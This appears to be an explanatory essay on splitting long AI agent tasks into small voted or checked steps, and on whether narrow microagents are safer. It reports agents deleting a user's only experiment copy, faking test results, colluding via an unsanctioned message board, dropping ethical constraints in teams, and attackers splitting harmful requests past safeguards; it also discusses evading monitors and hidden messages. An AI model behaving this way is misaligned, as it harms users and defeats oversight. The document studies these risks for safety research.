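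A software migration, such as moving a large program to a new version of its programming language, comes fairly close to being divisible into small checkable steps. The work can be split by file, and the compiler and tests can reject many wrong changes. It is harder to keep the state small, because a decision made in one file may affect hundreds of others. The closest evidence on migrations comes from the bug-fixing runs, although they averaged only 28 steps. In 76% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the first one, yet agents still solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues credit failing tests and error messages for this. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed their first mistake but recovered only 19% of the time, which the team attributes to poorer feedback. The terminal tasks may also have been harder.

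A migration can run on a copy of the program until the checks pass, but agents that work on the original can do lasting damage. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

In open-ended research, the result of one experiment often determines what the next should be, so nobody can list the steps in advance. A program can check some parts, such as a statistical calculation, but not the choice of a promising hypothesis. Rahman and colleagues found agents that invented results or faked a successful test, mainly on loosely defined scientific tasks where no program checked the outcome. Retrying until a weak check passes would favour such results.

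A negotiation by e-mail is the worst fit. The later steps depend on the other side's replies, and nobody may ever learn whether an offer was right, because what the other side would have accepted stays hidden. Ten model calls could agree on an offer that gives away too much. A controller can still hold each message as a draft and check the recipient, the price limit and any confidential details. Checking the recipient would have caught the message that the agent in the "Alex Turner" example sent to the wrong colleague, but it would not show whether the message was good tactics.

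*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives a reason for optimism about dividing harder tasks. Anything a language model does already breaks down into elementary operations on a chip, so there may be a useful division, still expressed in words, somewhere between those operations and the whole task. This is weak support, because the chip operations work on billions of numbers that no microagent could read, and their existence doesn't imply that a division with a compact state exists.

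### When the plan is wrong

Suppose a system splits 47 × 36 into 40 × 30 and 7 × 6 and adds the results. It gets 1,200 + 42 = 1,242, with every step correct. The right answer is 1,692, because the plan left out 40 × 6 and 7 × 30. If *q* is the probability that the plan is right, the whole task succeeds with probability

*q* × (the probability that every step is right, given a correct plan).

Voting on the steps raises only the chance that the plan is carried out correctly. If the plan is right 90% of the time, the task fails one time in ten even with perfect execution.

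*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls these sub-plan errors. The agent understands the goal but divides it into steps that are wrong, incomplete or in a bad order. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, a flawed overall strategy was the most common single type of mistake. The first mistake was a reasoning or planning error in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were more common as a group, but about two thirds of them resulted from an earlier error.

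Planning errors are hard to catch one step at a time because a bad step can look good until much later. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents in fully predictable environments. Agents that chose whichever next step looked best went wrong early and rarely recovered, even when they kept several candidate paths open. Agents that looked ahead and judged whole paths stayed on course longer and recovered more often. *PIVOT* (2026) found that errors appeared when a model assembled its plan but had become irrecoverable several steps earlier, so correcting the final output didn't fix their cause.

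A controller could take a vote on the plan, but it would have to recognise when two plans are equivalent. For the multiplication above, 40 × 36 + 7 × 36, 47 × 30 + 47 × 6 and 50 × 36 − 3 × 36 are all correct, but an exact comparison would split the vote among them. The problem is worse with plans for a software migration, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

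*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing a task into units whose outputs are easy to compare. This helps with checking the steps but leaves the division itself unchecked. Another option is to check each plan separately. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a paper on debates between AI systems, defines a suitable procedure, called an aggregator, that receives a problem, a proposed split and the answers to the parts. It can accept a split only if correct answers to the parts produce the correct answer to the whole, and it may reject a correct split that is too hard to verify. A controller with an aggregator never has to compare two plans, but it loses some good but unusual ones. For most practical tasks, however, nobody has a reliable aggregator.

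### Where errors enter long runs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. The decisive fault occurred while the agents were acting in 34 runs and while they were planning in 24. In another 13, the fault was already present when the task was handed over. In ten of these, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents answered the wrong question. Overall, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place.

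In 35 runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The study also assessed which controls could have observed and reached each fault.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
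| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops agents making no progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Tests | 21% |

These percentages show what each control might have caught, but nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A language model did all the annotation, though its choice of the decisive step was within one step of the human label in 59% of the cases that had one. Nearly all the runs took place in sandboxes, so they offer no evidence about tasks like the negotiation.

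The controller can also cause errors. In 26 of 58 runs of one system in the source data, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the controller then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### What gets lost between agents

Even a correct division has a cost when agents have to summarise their work for one another. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates this cost for a tree of agents. The agents at the bottom discover *N* separate findings, such as facts from a search. Each agent above them reads *b* items and passes up a summary, in which any one item survives with probability

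*r*(*b*) = *C* *b*^(−*δ*).

Here *C* is the chance that a single item survives when nothing competes with it, and *δ* measures how quickly items get lost as they accumulate.

A single agent that reads everything keeps *N* × *r*(*N*) = *C* *N*^(1 − *δ*) findings on average. In a tree with *k* levels of summaries, each agent reads only *b* = *N*^(1/*k*) items, but every finding has to survive *k* times. The *k* factors of *b*^(−*δ*) multiply to *N*^(−*δ*), exactly the loss that a single agent suffers. Smaller contexts therefore save nothing in this model, and each level adds another factor of *C*. An agent may also misunderstand the instructions, or brief, it receives from the agent above. If a brief is understood with probability *μ*, the expected number of findings that reach the top is

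*Y* = *C*^*k* *μ*^(*k* − 1) *N*^(1 − *δ*).

He estimated the constants from existing records. In 600 runs of a research agent, the agent became less likely to ever use a source as sources accumulated, which gave a *δ* of about 0.34. In the same runs, 550 searches returned exactly one result, and the agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57% of the time, which is the estimate of *C*. In 1,012 multi-agent runs, coordination failures became more common as the number of handoffs rose. The best fit gave *μ* = 0.939, meaning that about one brief in sixteen fails. Each extra level therefore keeps 0.571 × 0.939, or 54%, of the findings.

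He's argument for any extra levels concerns the agent at the top, whose context lasts for the whole task. If each item it reads is wrong with probability *ε*, its context stays error-free with probability (1 − *ε*)^(*N*^(1/*k*)). The following table applies the formulas to 10,000 findings with *ε* = 2%.

| Levels | Items the top agent reads | Findings kept, compared with one level | Chance of no errors at the top | Product of the last two |
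|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 54% | 13% | 7% |
| 3 | 22 | 29% | 65% | 19% |
| 4 | 10 | 15% | 82% | 13% |

Three levels are best here. The best number of levels rises slowly with the number of findings, from two for a hundred findings to nine for 10^16. Cost is another reason to divide large tasks, because long contexts are expensive. Once a task has about 400 findings, two levels deliver more than one level for the same spending.

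The 57% is a weak estimate of what agents lose when they report to each other. It comes from search results, not agents' reports, and it counts a result as lost even if the agent ignored it as irrelevant, which a good summary should do. The figure for briefs depends almost entirely on one multi-agent system, and the model treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss. The calculation for the top agent assumes that a single wrong item is ruinous. He acknowledges these limits, and the argument for shallow trees still holds under moderate changes in the constants.

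The law also applies only where a model rewrites what it passes on. MAKER's controller copied the position of the disks exactly, so a million handoffs lost nothing. A compact state matters so much because ordinary software can carry it in a short record. When the state is too large for that, a model has to summarize it at every handoff.

### Trees of agents that vote

The agents in He's trees do different work, so adding more of them provides no redundancy. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse a tree in which all the agents at the bottom answer the same yes-or-no question. Every agent above them reads *b* answers, where *b* is odd, and passes on the majority. Measure an agent's advantage over guessing as its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong. When that advantage is small, each level multiplies it by

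*α* = *γ*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*g*), where *g* = *b* C(*b* − 1, (*b* − 1)/2)/2^(*b* − 1).

The factor *g* is the gain from an ideal majority vote, which is 1.5 for three answers and 1.875 for five. *γ* is one minus twice the chance that a message flips in transit, and *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' errors.

If *α* is greater than 1, the advantage grows from level to level and settles at a fixed value. Otherwise it shrinks until the top answer is no better than a coin toss. This change at *α* = 1 is the phase transition. With three independent answers, *α* is greater than 1 only if messages flip less than one time in six, which is von Neumann's limit for majority voting. For larger odd numbers of answers, the condition matches Evans and Schulman's formula. Correlation between agents makes the condition stricter. With five answers and messages that flip 20% of the time, *α* is 1.125 for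 independent agents but falls below 1 once the correlation passes about 0.24.

The theory underestimates the effect of shared errors. If no messages flip, it predicts that a deep enough tree becomes perfectly accurate at any correlation below 1. This is because it assumes that shared failures occur independently at each agent in the tree, so higher levels can outvote them. But a shared misconception would affect the whole tree at once, and in Kohli's test all nine models were wrong together on about 5% of the items. Liu and colleagues' simulations can't reveal this problem because they generated their data from the same assumptions.

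The paper also proves that no tree can beat a single aggregator that reads every answer directly, so trees are useful only when the answers don't fit in one context. The context limit hardly matters for simple votes, because an ordinary program can count any number of answers.

### Checks that overlap

In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) model a task as many small true-or-false claims, with checks that each cover a few claims. An agent may abstain on a claim, a check may time out, and a message may get lost. They assume that whatever does arrive is correct.

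The paper's example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic error in step 3. The agents reviewing steps 1 and 2 approve them, and those reviewing steps 3 and 4 abstain. A check covering steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 must be right. A check covering steps 1, 2 and 3 fails. Since steps 1 and 2 are known to be right, the error must be in step 3, although no agent identified it directly. If the reviewer of step 2 had also abstained, the failed check would not have been enough to determine which of steps 2 and 3 was wrong. Those two steps would form a stopping set, a group of claims that the available checks can't resolve, however many rounds of messages the agents exchange.

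For large networks, a method called density evolution predicts the share of claims that stay unresolved. In the simplest case, each check reports whether an odd number of its claims are true, and the theory reduces to the standard analysis of a family of error-correcting codes. Suppose each claim belongs to three checks, each check covers six claims, and a share *a* of the claims starts out unresolved. A check can settle a claim only if it knows the other five. If *x* is the chance that a claim's message to a check is still unresolved, then after another round it is

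*x*′ = *a*(1 − (1 − *x*)^5)^2.

When *a* is below about 43%, repeated rounds bring *x* to zero. At 45%, about 32% of the claims stay unresolved forever.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also show that well-placed extra checks can eliminate all small stopping sets. This is useful in a migration, where it is hard to tell from a failed test which of several unverified changes caused the failure.

The theory assumes that no check ever approves a wrong claim, which excludes most language-model judges. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in long runs, and the best located it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the terminal runs. All six were also biased, either flagging too many correct runs or missing real failures. The theory suits proof checkers and compilers much better, but it also assumes that the network of checks has few short loops and that no claim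 has very many others depending on it. Large programs often break this last assumption because they have modules that nearly everything else uses.

### Giving a stronger model larger steps

Designers can also leave the task whole and wait for better models. Strong evidence supports this strategy. Wang and colleagues cite a measurement of the length of tasks that agents complete half the time, where length is the time a person would need. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the measurement. Rahman and colleagues put the pace at roughly two doublings a year.

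Under the product rule, tasks that an agent completes 99% of the time are about 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. Agents would therefore reach 99% reliability at a given task length about six doublings after they reach 50%, or three to three and a half years later at these rates. The estimate is rough because the error rate may not be constant, but it shows why a 50% success rate is a poor guide to when an agent can work without correction.

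Another advantage of larger steps is that an agent that can see the whole task may notice that its plan is failing and change it, while a microagent that sees only one position and one rule can't. On a small scale, Pushkin and Abbé similarly found that longer calls did better at the hardest steps of the Checkers puzzle. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, a voting tree can increase an agent's small advantage over guessing no faster than the square root of the number of agents, so if quadrupling one agent's budget at least doubles its advantage, the tree has no long-run edge over the single agent.

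A designer can treat the whole task as one step and still verify the result. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in agents' runs, then used it to choose the best of several complete attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software bugs, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data. This method needs only a fresh copy of the environment for each attempt and a way to recognise a good result, so the task doesn't have to be divided into steps or have a compact state.

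Working on a copy is essential because one large step can contain many harmful actions. The team's audit found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task. Three quarters were irreversible, and a keyword search missed 77% of them. If an attempt at a software migration goes wrong, the controller can discard it along with the damaged copy. That doesn't work for an e-mail that the other side has already read.

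## Would a system of many narrow agents be safer?

An agent that handles a whole task can do a lot of damage, and some researchers hope that dividing the task into small steps will make AI systems safer as well as more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* argues that a microagent, which handles a single step, receives little information and can affect little outside that step, so people can confine and audit it more easily. It also argues that agents working independently on separate steps have few chances to collude, and that using small models for most of the work avoids harmful behaviour that may arise in more powerful ones. The paper adds that if AI systems could suffer, relying on small models with narrow tasks might make it less likely that a sentient one emerges by accident.

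The million-step run tested none of these claims. It measured only whether the moves were right. Its agents could only write down the positions of disks, so they had no opportunity to do harm.

### Services and factored cognition

The idea is older than language-model agents. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals. He expected general capability to come from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One service would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover every task even if no single service could do everything. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

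MAKER limits what each agent knows, but Drexler mainly wanted to limit what each system is for. A translation system may need to know a great deal about chemistry and history, but its task is only to translate, and acquiring money or computers would not help it do that. He argued that stronger optimisation makes such a system safer, because any effort it spends on something else lowers its performance at its task. Developers could also test components separately and have rival systems criticise each other's proposals. He did not think such systems were safe by default, because people could use them to cause harm or to build the dangerous kind of agent, and connected systems might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build.

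The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others developed a related idea, factored cognition, which divides thinking instead of work in the world. Each person or model answers one small piece of a hard question without seeing the rest. If people can check every piece, they might be able to supervise reasoning that none of them could follow as a whole.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with human participants. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, supported by a small tree of subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

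With two-level trees, 10 of the 24 true claims passed and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so the ratio of true to false acceptances was about ten. But the team chose the settings that produced this result after seeing the data. With another reasonable choice, half of the true claims passed and about a third of the false ones, a ratio of roughly 1.5. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the trees helped. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

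The judges' mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw nothing else could reasonably believe it. Remarks scattered through the review showed that the characters were older, but no short quotation could convey this. In eight of the nine false claims that Ought examined in detail, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. Dividing the review made each piece easier to judge but hid evidence the judges needed. Ought expected larger trees to do better but did not test them in this experiment.

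### Reliability is not safety

Nancy Leveson, who tested N-version programming with John Knight, argues that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause harm. Accidents often come from interactions among parts that all work as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its legs triggered a brief sensor signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. A majority vote among three copies of that software would not have prevented the crash, because all three would have responded to the signal in the same way.

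Voting corrects steps that depart from the plan, whatever the plan is for. If a model errs once in a hundred steps, a fraud that takes a thousand steps will almost certainly fail. If each step is instead decided by voting with a required lead of four votes, and errors are independent, the fraud will almost certainly succeed. More reliable agents are safer only if the plan and the specifications are safe.

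### When harmless parts add up to harm

Suppose a company lets each of its agents pay up to $1,000 without approval. If fifty agents each send $900 to the same account, the company loses $45,000 even though every agent stayed within its limit. A vote on each payment would approve it. Attackers can deliberately divide a harmful action in the same way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and got models that were safe on their own to help with it.

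*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that inspecting the agents one at a time can't fully solve this problem. Suppose agents A1 and B1 each write half of a harmful program, and A2 and B2 each write half of another. Halves from different programs don't fit together, so A1 with B2 is a safe system, and so is A2 with B1. If an inspector wants to certify agents so that a system is safe exactly when all its agents are certified, all four agents must be certified, because each belongs to a safe system. But then A1 and B1 are both certified, and together they write a harmful program.

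An inspector could still guarantee safety with a stricter rule that rejects all four agents, but that rule would ban agents that are harmless in most combinations.

Somebody or something in the system might notice the harm as it builds up, but every candidate has a weakness.

| Who might notice | What they can see | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A microagent | One step | The step looks harmless |
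| The other voters | The same step | They lack the same context |
| A verifier | An answer and its specification | The answer meets the specification |
| The controller | Every step and result | It applies only the rules somebody wrote |
| The planner | The whole plan | It may be the source of the harm |
| A person | The purpose of the task | There are too many steps to read |

The controller is the best place for simple rules, such as one that adds up the fifty payments and stops them when the total passes a limit. Detecting harm that nobody foresaw requires judgment about the work as a whole. A microagent's limited context makes it hard for it to plan something harmful, but also to notice harm. Each record is easy to audit, but a person who spent one minute on every accepted step of the million-step run would need almost nine years of full-time work.

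A separate model could read all the records. However, *Pandora's Toolbox* points out that the agents in a system may belong to different parties, each with its own safety rules, so a single monitor might not have access to everything. Even a monitor with full access would have no general procedure for deciding whether the pieces of an arbitrary program together form a forbidden one.

### Teams compared with single agents

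To measure how dividing work affects behaviour, Shen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same model the same tasks as a single agent and as a team. In ten tasks, a consultancy advised a client on a goal such as raising a bank's profits, in situations based on real enforcement cases in the United States. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat. Every task set a business goal against ethical constraints, and the researchers scored the results on both. For the consultancy tasks, their ethical standard was the principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow.

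Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, with an average of 0.38 out of 1, against 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the difference in the consultancy tasks.

The transcripts suggest why. When a manager agent divided a task, constraints it left out of the subtasks tended to disappear. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work without considering ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, and the other agents stopped emailing them. In the news task, where false articles attracted more views, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written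 a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without comment.

The effect depends on the model. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Hospital treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap almost vanished in two settings and stayed the same in the third. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the two OpenAI models they tried. One of them, GPT-4.1, is a larger relative of the model MAKER used, and it scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. The results give little support to the hope that weaker models are safer, although the study did not compare models by size.

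Unlike microagents, the members of these teams had job titles, chose their own approaches and wrote to each other freely. A microagent has no colleagues who could ignore it, but it sees even less of the task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ethical constraints can be lost when work is divided among agents, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in MAKER's design.

### Copies can agree without communicating

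Voting removes random errors but can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose two suppliers are equally good, but a model slightly prefers one and chooses it 55% of the time. By the formula for first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting, a required lead of three votes raises that to 65%, a lead of eight to 83% and a lead of twenty to 98%. A bias that makes answers wrong contributes to the voting floor, but neither choice here is an error, so no test of accuracy would reveal this bias.

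A shared aim would be worse. If a model has learned to behave badly in certain situations, copies that receive the same prompt may all do so without exchanging messages, and their unanimous vote would make the result look trustworthy.

Drexler argued that designers can prevent collusion, and he listed the conditions that make it difficult. The million-step run met only some of them.

| Condition that hinders collusion | The million-step run |
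|---|---|
| Many agents would have to take part | Three votes could decide a step |
| One defector is enough to stop it | A dissenting vote only delayed the result |
| The agents have different histories and aims | Every call used the same model |
| Each agent acts once and can't observe most actions | Yes |
| The agents know little about their common situation | Partly, since the prompts were nearly identical |

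Diversity is harder to achieve than it looked in 2019. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, says the original report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task. Developers now mostly adapt large general models, called foundation models, to many tasks. A "narrow" service is often a general model with a narrow prompt, and it may share its biases with thousands of other services.

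Agents may also find ways to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites work in which language-model agents colluded tacitly without being told to, or conformed to their peers. It concludes that safety depends on the rules by which agents interact as well as on each model.

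### Where the planning happens

People wrote the strategy for the Hanoi puzzle, but for most new tasks a model would have to write the decomposition. If one capable model does so, the system's safety depends on that model. A planner with a harmful aim could divide it into harmless-looking instructions, which the microagents would carry out with very few errors. The planner could also cause harm unintentionally by failing to pass on a constraint, as the managers in the team experiment did.

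Voting on the decomposition, as in MAKER's multiplication experiment, would not remove a bias that all the voters share.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that a planning service that combines other services to perform arbitrary tasks needs a broad understanding of the world and must follow complex plans over long periods. If it has goals of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue them. He also saw a dilemma for the whole approach, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

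Drexler would divide the planning too. In his sketch of an engineering system, one service turns a client's wishes into a technical specification, others propose designs, and others simulate and score them. People then choose from the options. If developers reward an adviser for results in the world, it benefits from persuading the client to accept its advice. To remove that incentive, Drexler proposed scoring each proposal by what would happen if the client accepted it. Persuasion would then not raise the adviser's score, although he conceded that competition for customers could still favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear.

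This design is reasonable, but it needs planning tasks that people can divide, and Ngo doubted that there are many. To write his reply, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's view in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work.

A system might also have no central planner to inspect. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In that case, keeping each agent narrow would not prevent the system as a whole from being generally intelligent.

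### Interfaces, critics and permissions

Supporters of narrow agents can answer many of these objections with better engineering. For example, they can send all communication through interfaces that the controller logs. This works best on simple, well-defined tasks, where each step has a single right answer in a fixed format and the danger is usually smallest. In the Hanoi puzzle, the controller discarded the agent's reasoning, and the agent could not hide a message in the disk positions it passed on without getting the step wrong. A written summary can be correct in many ways, which leaves room for hidden messages and honest omissions.

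Another safeguard is to use different models, preferably as critics that can each veto a plan instead of as voters. Suppose three critics each miss a harmful plan 20% of the time, independently. If the majority decides, the plan gets through 10.4% of the time. If any critic can veto it, that falls to 0.8%. Vetoes also stop more harmless work. If each critic wrongly objects to 5% of harmless plans, majority voting blocks 0.7% of them and vetoes block 14%. In practice, models from different companies share many errors, so the benefit would be smaller. Giving the critics different information and different goals, as Drexler recommended, may matter more than choosing different developers.

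Limited permissions are the most dependable protection because they don't rely on a model's judgment or intentions. An agent that can't send payments can't be tricked into sending one. However, the limits have to apply to the system as a whole, including totals and combinations of actions, because a planner that can assign work to every agent effectively has all their permissions.

### The pull towards broader agents

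Even if narrow agents were safer, companies might not use them. Ngo argued that people can't design the best way to divide up thinking, so systems that learn their own internal structure will outperform those built from parts that people can understand. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, so one system that does them all is more efficient. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) supports a more limited version of this view. It found experimentally that subagents tend to help when the parts of a task are loosely connected, and that a single agent is often better when they are tightly connected.

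People may also come under pressure to give up control. Ngo saw little commercial reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice or on how other systems carry it out. The services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler accepted that speed favours AI control in areas such as missile defence and financial trading, but he thought that in long-term strategy people would have time to choose among options and would not want to give up their authority. That may hold for heads of government, but a company that waits for human approval at every important decision could lose business to one that doesn't.

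### What a test would look like

The case for microagents still rests mostly on argument. Software can enforce narrow permissions, and the experiments by Ought and by Shen and colleagues show drawbacks of a narrow view. But neither group tested whether microagents collude less or whether auditors catch more harm in their work. The welfare argument is even harder to test, because there is no accepted way to tell whether a model can suffer. It also may not favour microagents, since dividing a task can replace one model call with millions.

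A direct test of safety would keep the model and the task fixed and vary only how finely the system divides the work. Researchers could plant a harmful aim in the plan in some runs and in the model in others. They would then measure how often the harm occurs, how often the system stops it, and how much harmless work the safeguards block.
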